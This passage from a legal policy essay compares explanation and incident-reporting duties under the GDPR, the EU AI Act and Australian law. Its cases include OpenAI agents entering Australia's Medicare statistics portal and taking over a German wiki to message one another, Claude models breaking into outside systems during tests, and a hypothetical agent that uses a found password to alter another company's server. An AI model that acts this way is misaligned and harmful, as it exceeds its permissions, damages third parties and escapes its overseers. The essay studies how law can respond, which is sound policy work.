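That ruling became final, but the company gave CK no further information. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what a proper answer would contain. The expert said it should include the data about her that the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer.

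She had good reason to want a check. The assessment behind the refusal had concluded that she couldn't afford €10 a month, but the information the company had sent showed that her credit standing was very good.

The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required. The CJEU first compared the language versions of Article 15. Where the English text says "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese versions use terms closer to "useful", and the Romanian uses one closer to "relevant". Where the English says "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words for "procedure" and "principles". The judges treated these senses as complementary. Turning to the article's purpose, they reasoned that a person has the right to contest an automated decision and cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for it. They concluded that Article 15 provides "a genuine right to an explanation",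 covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for that person.

The judgment also describes what an adequate explanation looks like:

- It sets out the procedure and principles the company actually applied, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how.
- It is concise and intelligible. Handing over a complex formula fails this test, and so does a description of every step in the process.
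- The complexity of the system is no excuse for not giving one.
- For a credit profile, it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

Ms Ortega's invented scorecard illustrates the last item. She scored 150 and needed 205. If she paid down her cards and stayed in her job until she matched the average successful applicant on both, she would gain 30 points and 22 points and reach 202, which is still a refusal. She would pass only by also matching that average on late payments, for another 15 points. An American notice can legally omit all this. She would learn from an explanation of the kind the CJEU describes that fixing two of the three problems in her letter won't get her the loan.

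The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that the company must give CK the profile it had actually supplied to the operator, if she didn't have it, and explain how that profile came to differ from the one she had received. But it created no general right to verify the explanation independently. The Vienna judges had warned that without such a right, a company could send false information without anyone noticing, as seems to have happened here.

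On whether the right exists, the judgment settles the argument of 2017 largely in favour of Selbst and Powles. The recital's weak legal status turned out not to matter much, since the Court used it to interpret a binding article. Wachter and colleagues had read the text closely and their historical point was correct, but a right that the negotiators left out of Article 22 has come back through Article 15. The judgment doesn't help people whose cases fall outside the chain of conditions. (Article 86 of the AI Act now gives some of them a separate right.)

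Edwards and Veale's objection still holds. CK had to go through a regulator, an enforcement office and three courts over a €10 contract, when most people would have gone to another phone company. The CJEU's ruling came more than five years after she had won a final judgment in Austria. Even then, the national court still had to decide the case, as the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) notes about all such references.

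### Trade secrets

Austrian law supported Dun & Bradstreet's defence. As a rule, it denied a person access to information if disclosure would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes the explanation contains trade secrets must give the material to the regulator or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person gets to see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, which would have been a problem with the expert's list of twelve months of scores.

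Trade secrets remain protected under this procedure, and CK may never see some of what the expert asked for. But the company no longer judges its own claim to secrecy, and the weighing must not leave the person with nothing. The duty now has a second audience, which may see a good deal more than CK does. This is a fairly mild burden for the company, but an applicant who wants to contest an explanation has to file a complaint or a lawsuit.

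### Proposed changes in the EU, and the British revision

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposed text replaces the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with rules on when a company may make them. It also settles a long-standing uncertainty by establishing that automation could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. Under this text, CK's operator would have found it easier to justify automating her credit check, but she would probably have kept her right to an explanation of it, because the safeguards and Article 15 would remain.

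The member states disliked the proposed change to Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the first compromise text in the Council, where the governments negotiate, appeared to have removed it. The governments agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the position's main changes to the GDPR, including new rules on sensitive data and AI training, and mentions none to Article 22.

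A second proposal would have changed the first condition, that the data be personal. The Commission wanted data to no longer count as personal for an organisation that can't itself identify the individual, even if somebody else could. Truth on the Market, a law and economics blog, had urged the EU to adopt this change and complains that much of the reform has shrunk to recitals and regulators' guidance. The European Data Protection Supervisor warned that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". White reports that the Council kept the existing definition.

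Negotiations between the Council and the European Parliament can't start until the Parliament has a position too. On 7 December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the Parliament had paused its talks because of splits inside the European People's Party, the Parliament's largest group. The AI part of the package became law in July, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the GDPR amendments were a separate file. For now, Article 22 is the same as it was when CK asked for her explanation.

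The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since gone further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since February 2026. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. The old restrictions survive mainly for sensitive data such as health records. In return, organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions made about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

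The British trigger is also worded differently. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and to judge this the organisation must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. That comes close to putting the European guidelines into statute. British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet judgment into account, but it doesn't bind them.

### Three agents

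All of this law developed around scores. An AI agent may take many actions in one run, and the GDPR's conditions apply to each action separately.

Suppose a letting agency in Vienna gives an AI agent 80 applications for a flat. The agent reads payslips, looks up the applicants online, picks five for viewings and sends the others a rejection. It makes these decisions using personal data and without human review, and losing the chance of a home is very likely a significant effect, at least if the agency controls many flats. The rejected applicants can demand an explanation. If a specialist company runs the agent and landlords nearly always follow its ranking, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that this company owes the explanation, though the Court was ruling on credit scores and hasn't yet extended the point to tenants.

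A true explanation may be harder to give for an agent built on a language model than for a scorecard. If asked, the agent will write plausible reasons for any rejection, but those need not be what determined the outcome. The judgment requires an explanation of the procedure the company actually applied. One way to find out would be to run the agent again with a detail changed, say a monthly income of €2,600 instead of €2,200, and see whether the applicant gets a viewing. Since such agents don't always produce the same answer twice, the agency would have to do this several times, and it would need to have kept the web pages the agent read.

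Now suppose a software company asks an agent to estimate how many Austrian hospitals might buy its scheduling tool, and the agent compiles a file on 300 hospital managers with their names, career histories and telephone numbers. The GDPR applies because this is personal data. The company needs a legal ground for the processing and must give the managers a general notice under Article 14, unless that would take disproportionate effort. But because the agent produces a market estimate and makes no decision about any manager, the managers have no right to learn why it collected the file or how it chose whom to include. They can request a copy of their own data under Article 15 if they find out that the file exists.

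If the agent then chose 20 of the managers for a sales call, that would arguably be a decision, but hardly one with a significant effect. The GDPR's test would then fail on the effect instead of on the lack of a decision.

In the third case, the Northfield agent tripled the minimum length of employment. It used aggregate default rates, not personal data, so the GDPR doesn't apply to that night's work, however many people the change excludes.

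| Agent | Personal data? | Decision about a person? | Solely automated? | Significant effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects tenants | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless somebody really reviews the choice | Very likely |
| Compiles a file on managers for a market estimate | Yes | No: drops out here | | |
| Rewrites lending policy from default tables | No: drops out here | | | |

Refusing Ms Ortega the next morning is a separate act, and it would meet every condition if Northfield lent in Austria. She could learn that the minimum is three years and that she would have passed with one more year in her job, which is more than she learns from the American letter. It is uncertain whether she could also learn that an AI agent had set the minimum the night before. The Vienna court had asked specifically whether CK was entitled to know where the parameters in her assessment came from, and the CJEU's general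 answer neither includes nor excludes this.

### The duty to report a data breach

The GDPR also imposes transparency duties after a personal data breach, whether or not a decision has been made about anyone. A breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. Article 33 requires the organisation responsible for the data to notify its regulator, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely. Article 34 requires it to tell the affected individuals if the risk to them is likely to be high.

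An agent could easily trigger this duty. If it broke into a hospital's server and opened patient files, the hospital would have to report what happened, roughly how many people were affected and what it was doing about it. The duty falls on the hospital, which is in charge of the files. Article 33 doesn't require the company that ran the agent to tell the hospital anything, even though that company has the logs and may know about the intrusion weeks before the hospital does. If the agent reached no personal data, as appears to be true of the Medicare incident, there would be no breach to report.

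The Digital Omnibus would also loosen this duty. The Commission proposed that organisations report only breaches likely to pose a high risk, and within 96 hours. It also wanted companies to have one central contact point for the reporting duties in various EU digital laws. A Commission official quoted in heise online's *Digital "Omnibus"* called this a real improvement for companies. The Council prefers an entry point in each member state, according to White. Neither version would require the operator of an intruding agent to report to the organisation the agent broke into.

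## The EU AI Act: one law with both triggers

The GDPR has two gaps that matter for AI agents. Its rules on automated decisions don't cover a loan refusal if a loan officer really weighs the applicant's score, and it doesn't apply at all if an agent breaks into a server without reaching personal data. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, could in principle fill both gaps, because it has one rule based on who is affected and another based on what the system can do. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions about them. A separate chapter requires developers of the most powerful models to report to regulators, whatever their customers use the models for.

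### Article 86, clause by clause

Suppose it is 2028 and Northfield lends in Vienna, using a scoring system it bought that year. A loan officer looks at Ms Ortega's score and her bank statements and refuses her. Article 86, in the text the European Commission publishes, entitles her to an explanation if these conditions hold:

- She is subject to a decision that the deployer, Northfield, has taken.
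- Northfield took it on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. Software need not have made the decision alone. Recital 171 uses the words "based mainly", which is looser than the GDPR's "solely".
- The decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way.
- She considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Her own view counts here, so Northfield can't turn her away because it sees no harm.

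Northfield then has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It might say that the system gave her 150 points against a pass mark of 205, and that her card balances and short employment counted most. It might add that the officer could have overruled the score but found no reason to do so in her bank statements. This explains the decision more than the model. The article sets no deadline for the explanation, whereas the GDPR normally allows a month.

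Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A fully automated refusal like CK's therefore still falls under the GDPR's right of access, and Article 86 mainly helps people like Ms Ortega, whose cases also involved a human. EU and national law can also make exceptions to Article 86.

Annex III lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The credit entry covers the creditworthiness of natural persons, so the bakery with twelve employees would get no explanation under this law either.

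Two other articles make the right usable. Under Article 26, deployers must tell people when a listed system makes or helps make decisions about them, so Ms Ortega would know to ask. Under Article 13, the provider must design a high-risk system so that deployers such as Northfield can interpret its output, and must give them instructions covering its capabilities, limitations, accuracy and foreseeable risks. Ms Ortega has no right to see those instructions.

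### Power, water and traffic

Article 86 leaves out one of the eight areas in Annex III, critical infrastructure, which covers safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, these systems are high-risk because their failure could endanger lives and disrupt social and economic activity. Its examples include a system that adjusts traffic lights and one that looks for anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution or shutdown.

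So a rejected jobseeker can ask for an explanation, but a household that lost its electricity can't. Neither Article 86 nor recital 171 gives a reason. One plausible reason is that a grid system mostly makes decisions about power lines, so the households that lose power are rarely "subject to a decision" in the sense of Article 86. The Act also exempts infrastructure systems from the fundamental rights assessment that some deployers must carry out, which fits this reading. Legislators may also have been concerned about security, since a detailed account of how a control system responds to a fault could help an attacker. Providers register infrastructure systems nationally instead of in the EU-wide database, which suggests that legislators considered secrecy.

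These reasons are strong for an ordinary malfunction but weaker when a system has to choose among people. For example, during a shortage a grid system might rank districts for disconnection and cut off the same one three evenings in a row, interrupting a resident's home dialysis. That choice would seriously affect households the operator could identify. Regulators could handle the security problem much as the CJEU handled trade secrets, by reviewing the sensitive parts themselves and deciding what the household may read.

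The Act requires providers to report the same harm to regulators quickly. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system normally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident to the national authority, but only two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

### No practical effect before December 2027

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act because the technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and compliance had become more burdensome than expected, according to its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

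Article 86 belongs to Chapter IX, which was not postponed, so on paper it already applies. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, under which most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026 or earlier. A few new prohibitions started on 2 December 2026, and the high-risk rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III start later.

But Article 6, which makes Annex III systems high-risk, is in the postponed part. Until it applies, no system is legally high-risk, so there is none that a request under Article 86 could cover. An applicant could argue that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, so a court can read the list without Article 6. That argument isn't hopeless, but Articles 13 and 26 are also on hold. A bank would have to explain a system to applicants before it had any duty to tell them about the system, and before the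 provider had any duty to give the bank instructions. Article 86 will probably have no practical effect before 2 December 2027.

Even then, under the amended Article 111, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if their design later changes significantly. If Northfield had kept an unchanged scorecard from 2025, Ms Ortega would probably have no right under Article 86 in 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

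### Duties on the largest models

The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. It covers models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. Their providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the models, and publish a summary of the training data.

More duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The law presumes this when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Critics doubt that the amount of computing is a good measure of capability. A provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and the provider may argue that its model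 is an exception.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria, in Annex XIII, include the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output, the number of users, and the results of capability tests. The model's autonomy and the tools it can use also count, and the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* notes that they can be decisive. This is the closest the Act comes to an autonomy rule, but it only helps decide which models get the heavier duties. A company doesn't owe anybody information just because it gives an agent more freedom.

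Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, helped draft. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that signing the Code is voluntary, but that providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the Act. Providers of systemic-risk models must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must test the model as part of an agent that uses tools over many steps, as well as on single questions. If a risk is unacceptable, they must restrict or hold off on deployment.

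Article 55 requires providers of these models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Fortune (2026) reports a two-day limit for the most severe incidents, although it attributes the limits to Article 55 rather than the Code.

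The table shows who gets what under the Act:

| Information | Trigger | Who gives it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | A high-risk system | System provider | Deployer |
| Explanation (Article 86) | A significant decision based on a listed system, except in critical infrastructure | Deployer | The person decided about, on request |
| Notice of dealing with AI (Article 50) | A system meant to interact with people | System provider | Those people |
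| Labels on deepfakes and some AI-written text (Article 50) | Publication of the content | Deployer | Whoever sees it |
| Model documentation | A general-purpose model | Model provider | Companies building on the model; regulators on request |
| Summary of training data | A general-purpose model | Model provider | The public |
| Serious-incident report (Article 55) | A serious incident with a systemic-risk model | Model provider | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

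The last column doesn't include organisations whose systems an agent has damaged, except perhaps as members of the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* makes the same point about incident reports under the Code, which go to authorities, not the public.

### Where agents fit

The Act does not define an AI agent. The Commission considers a definition unnecessary because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and, together with its interface, counts as an AI system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes from this that an agent built on another company's model is two regulated objects, and that different companies may be responsible for each. The model's developer has the duties in the model chapter. If the agent is high-risk, its provider and deployer have the high-risk duties.

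Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents are AI systems but not necessarily high-risk ones. Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This test works for a tool that sorts CVs, but less well for an agent that does any office task a customer requests, because the provider may not know whether anybody will use it to pick job candidates.

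In May 2026, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* proposed that a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the examples or marketing promote them. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but under the draft an agent has to qualify as a whole. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, this means providers can't split an agent into harmless parts.

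If the final guidelines keep this approach, many all-purpose agents will have to meet the high-risk requirements, which include logging and human oversight. But a provider can avoid these requirements by clearly excluding the listed uses in all its materials, regardless of what the agent may do unsupervised. An agent that rewrites a warehouse's stock database all night can stay outside the high-risk rules, while a CV sorter that only makes suggestions falls under them. The guidelines won't be binding, since only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

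### A purchasing agent

A furniture maker in Lyon licenses a purchasing agent from a software company, which built it on a large model from another developer. The agent compares suppliers, negotiates by email, places orders of up to €20,000 and pays invoices without anyone's approval. In March it stops ordering from a family sawmill, which loses 40% of its sales.

Annex III doesn't list purchasing. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reaches a similar conclusion about agents that process invoices, which become high-risk if they assess creditworthiness. The furniture maker's agent might do that if it scored sole traders before paying them deposits. Otherwise the sawmill can't use Article 86, and the software company doesn't owe the furniture maker instructions under Article 13.

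Article 50 does require the software company to design the agent so that the sawmill's owner learns she is corresponding with an AI system. If the sawmill uses its own agent to answer, so that only software is involved, even this notice is not required. The model's developer must give the software company information about the model, and will have notified the Commission if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The sawmill receives neither the information nor the notification, and a lost customer does not count as a serious incident under the Act.

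The owner therefore learns that software wrote the emails but not why the orders stopped. It's debatable whether this is a flaw in the law, since a human buyer who dropped her as a supplier wouldn't owe her reasons either.

### A server agent

The second case is harder to dismiss. A hosting company in Tallinn lets an agent patch, restart and reconfigure the servers of 200 customers overnight. While looking for a missing update, the agent finds a password in a configuration file and uses it to enter a server that belongs to an unrelated logistics company. The agent changes some settings there, and the logistics company can't deliver anything for a day.

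Hosting may well count as critical digital infrastructure, but only safety components are high-risk. The Commission's draft examples include a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. They leave out systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise a network or predict its load, and for energy grids they leave out cybersecurity monitoring. The July amendment also excludes systems that serve only purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the category as a narrow gateway, and a server agent almost certainly falls outside it. Even if the agent did qualify, the logistics company would get no explanation, because critical infrastructure is the one area that Article 86 leaves out.

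Article 50 doesn't help either, because the agent dealt only with other machines. That leaves the report under Article 55, which the model developer must make. The hosting company has the logs and knows which servers the agent touched, but it isn't the model's provider, so it doesn't have to report under that article. The developer may have seen only a stream of requests. If the hosting company had used a smaller model that the Commission hadn't designated, Article 55 wouldn't apply to anyone.

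Other laws cover part of this. Under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, the hosting company may have to notify authorities, and sometimes its customers, of a significant incident affecting its own services, but the logistics company isn't a customer.

### Do the two sets of duties cover agents together?

The usual reply to complaints about gaps is that the two halves of the Act should be read together. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk for the think tank The Future Society, Staes-Polet stresses that the Act puts requirements on both the model and the agent built on it. After the agent incidents of summer 2026, the Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", and one of its spokespeople said that the EU already had "everything in place".

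This is largely true for regulators. The server agent's behaviour falls under the loss-of-control and cyber risks that signatories of the Code must test for. The AI Office can demand information, and since August 2026 it can restrict or recall models and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Orrick notes that the July amendment also made the Office the sole supervisor of systems that a developer builds on its own model. When OpenAI sells an agent based on an OpenAI model, the Office therefore supervises both the model and the agent.

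It is less clear whether these powers reach a model still in testing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act defines that as deliberate testing to gather data outside the laboratory, which doesn't easily describe an agent that got out by accident. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office has sent both companies formal requests for information after finding the documents they volunteered insufficient. Constantin also reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, calls the Act product legislation and sees no consensus on how it applies to unreleased models.

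The Commission seems to favour the wider reading. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. That report could have been required only if the duty covers at least some incidents that begin in a test. The Commission's view is not a ruling, but the Commission enforces the chapter.

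The other difficulty is that the model duties mostly start with the provider noticing a harm and reporting it. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web, outside researchers found the takeover, not OpenAI or the AI Office. Nobody had demonstrated any measurable harm, so the Code's deadlines didn't clearly apply. OpenAI eventually filed a report, but the Commission wouldn't say when. Benton (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament responded by urging the AI Office to use its powers instead of relying on companies to report themselves. The office has limited capacity to do so, since Stan (2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models.

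With more staff and a wider reading of Article 2, the AI Office would know more and could stop a dangerous model sooner, which may matter more to the logistics company than any letter. But these changes wouldn't affect who must be told. Even if OpenAI had reported the wiki takeover on the first day, Article 55 would have required it to inform the authorities, not the wiki's owner.

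## An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal

When a powerful model causes a serious incident, the EU requires its developer to tell the AI Office but not the organisation harmed. Australia required neither kind of notice in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI told the agency almost twelve weeks later, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public.

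Much of the public record comes from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Government Services, released them in parliament on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts them in order.

### What the agent did

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the safeguards it normally puts on its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body that compiles health statistics. It then turned to the Medicare portal and got in at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the date as 18 June, probably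 because it was still 18 June in California.

The portal lets researchers, journalists and anyone else download tables, but the agent also went into parts that the government says were not public. In its email to the agency, OpenAI said that the agent had read portions of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way to get back in.

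According to Novaknown, Albanese said that the agent had also written files to an internal server, a claim that OpenAI's published account at the time did not confirm. But the email, which ABC News later obtained, mentions the test file, so OpenAI had told the agency about at least one such file two weeks earlier.

The government has become more confident that the agent reached no personal information. On the day of the announcement, SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quoted Albanese as believing this "at this stage". By November he was calling it the "clear indication". Outsiders can't check this, because the evidence is OpenAI's review of its own records and an unpublished government report.

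Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported that the agent might have compromised three government systems besides Medicare's. By October, OpenAI had given notice of a sixth government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

### Who knew, and when

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the intrusion |
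|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
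| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |
| 29 September | OpenAI publishes an apology | 102 |

OpenAI apparently didn't know about the intrusion for most or all of the first 54 days. Its security team found it while looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) begins its account of the discovery with an earlier intrusion by OpenAI's models into the AI platform Hugging Face.

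The 29 days that followed are harder to excuse. OpenAI knew what its agent had done and which agency ran the server, and it had enough detail to write a useful email. It eventually wrote one, with the help of AI according to a Guardian report, but described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and sent it to the address that Services Australia gives the public for reporting flaws. Nobody at the agency noticed the email that day.

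The government was not especially fast either. Services Australia took five days, including a weekend, to confirm the vulnerability, and nine days passed before the news reached the prime minister's office. A law requiring developers to report would not speed up the government's response unless it also set up a place to send the reports. Still, OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 97 days the public waited.

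### What the law required

None of the duties that might have applied would have made OpenAI write to Services Australia.

**Explaining a decision.** This duty covers decisions about individuals. The agent made choices, such as giving up on the institute and trying the portal, but none was about an individual. Australia's new rule on disclosing automated decisions in privacy policies has the same limit, and it was not yet in force in June.

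Like the GDPR, Australia's Privacy Act makes the organisation that holds the data responsible for notifying people of a personal data breach. The duty applies when unauthorised access to personal information is likely to cause someone serious harm. As far as anyone knows, that did not happen here. If the agent had opened patient files, Services Australia would have had to tell the patients, but it did not know about the incident for 83 days.

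**Reporting a cyberattack.** Operators of critical infrastructure in Australia must report serious cyber incidents to the government within 12 hours of learning about them, and less serious ones within 72 hours. A statistics portal is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure. Even if it did, the duty would fall on the operator that suffered the attack. This makes sense when the intruder is a criminal gang, because a gang won't report its own attack. In June the intruder was an agent belonging to OpenAI, a large company with a security team and complete records, which knew about the attack four weeks before the victim did.

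Australia had no reporting rule for frontier developers. OpenAI had reporting duties in California and the EU, but even if either law covered the intrusion, the report would have gone to officials there, not to the Australian government.

The government's statements fit this reading. In its media release of 10 November, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government called the incident "unacceptable" and the disclosure "inadequate", but did not call either unlawful. OpenAI won't face criminal penalties over the portal, although several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution. When a journalist asked Albanese at that day's press conference whether this was because OpenAI had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare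 breach* (2026).

OpenAI therefore acted voluntarily, or at least in response to political pressure rather than a statute. It searched old runs, emailed the agency, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that after the story broke, the company apologised publicly and promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary committee on AI.

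The email was more useful than its reception suggests. It told the agency roughly what the AI agent had read and changed, which is most of what someone repairing a server needs to know first. A legal duty to report would mainly have added a deadline and a proper address for the report. If OpenAI had learned of the intrusion on 12 August, a 72-hour limit like the GDPR's would have expired on 15 August, and California's 15-day limit on 27 August. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because a deadline that starts at discovery gives a company no reason to look for intrusions.

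### Who was affected

Services Australia has the clearest claim to an account of the incident. Its staff had to confirm the flaw, fix it and work out what else might have happened, with analysts continuing overnight. They needed technical detail before anyone else heard about the flaw.

The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare has a weaker claim because the agent failed to reach its non-public data. But the institute would presumably still like to know about the attempt, if only to check that it really failed. Researchers and journalists who use the portal have an interest in knowing whether the agent altered any of the figures. OpenAI's account contains no evidence that it did.

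The statistics cover nearly everyone in Australia, but a table of services by state and age group combines so many people that the intrusion hardly affects any one of them. A letter to every Medicare cardholder would have alarmed people more than it helped them. This could change if the non-public files included tables with only two or three patients in a cell, since somebody who knows a patient can sometimes recognise them in such a table.

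Albanese called the direct implications "minor", but the wider public's interest has little to do with how much harm the agent did. This was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, and voters could reasonably want to hear about it when deciding what to think about AI companies or the state of government computers. Other organisations with similar servers also had a practical reason to want to know.

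These claims conflict over timing. Announcing a flaw before it is fixed invites others to exploit it, and the tabled messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI would go public before they were ready. A sensible order is to tell the agency first and the public after the repair. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September and Albanese spoke publicly nine days later, so the government's delay was fairly short. The public got the details from a senator's request and from journalists, and no AI law played a part.

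### A duty that would have fitted

Suppose Australia had had a rule like this:

> If an AI agent enters or alters a computer system without permission, the organisation that runs the agent must notify the system's owner within 72 hours of finding out.

The agent's access to somebody else's system triggers the duty. OpenAI would have had to make the disclosure to Services Australia. Nobody would have had to ask whether the files contained personal data, whether OpenAI had released the model, or how many operations it had used to train it. That last number would have been particularly hard to get, since the model was experimental and only OpenAI could have supplied it.

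The Medicare case shows that a duty to notify the victim can work without a capability threshold. A capability rule might also have covered the incident, because OpenAI is plainly a frontier developer, so the case doesn't prove that capability rules miss such intrusions. The difference between the two rules matters for smaller models. Under a victim-notice rule, the hosting company in Tallinn, whose agent used a stray password to enter a logistics company's server, would have had to notify the logistics company however weak its model was.

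The rule has problems of its own. "Without permission" is clear enough when OpenAI says its models were not authorised to do what they did. But agents visit huge numbers of websites, many of which have terms of use that forbid automated access. If every breach of those terms counted, site owners would receive so many notices that they would stop reading them. A legislator could limit the duty to agents that get past an access control or change something. The rule as worded also leaves out failed attempts, so the institute would have received no notice.

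It would also help that OpenAI was running its own model. When a customer runs the agent, the customer may have the logs while the developer has the expertise to interpret them, so the law would have to specify who writes the letter.

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models' instructions described the tests as simulations, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The incidents affected the owners of those systems and, in one case, potentially anyone who downloaded a malicious package that a model had uploaded to a public software repository. As in Australia, the public learned of the incidents because the company chose to disclose them. Victims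 would learn of an intrusion from a public post only if they came across it and recognised their own server in it, so a rule like the one above would also require a direct message. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic told the Australian committee on 6 October that it had reviewed its transcripts and found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems.

### Australia's response

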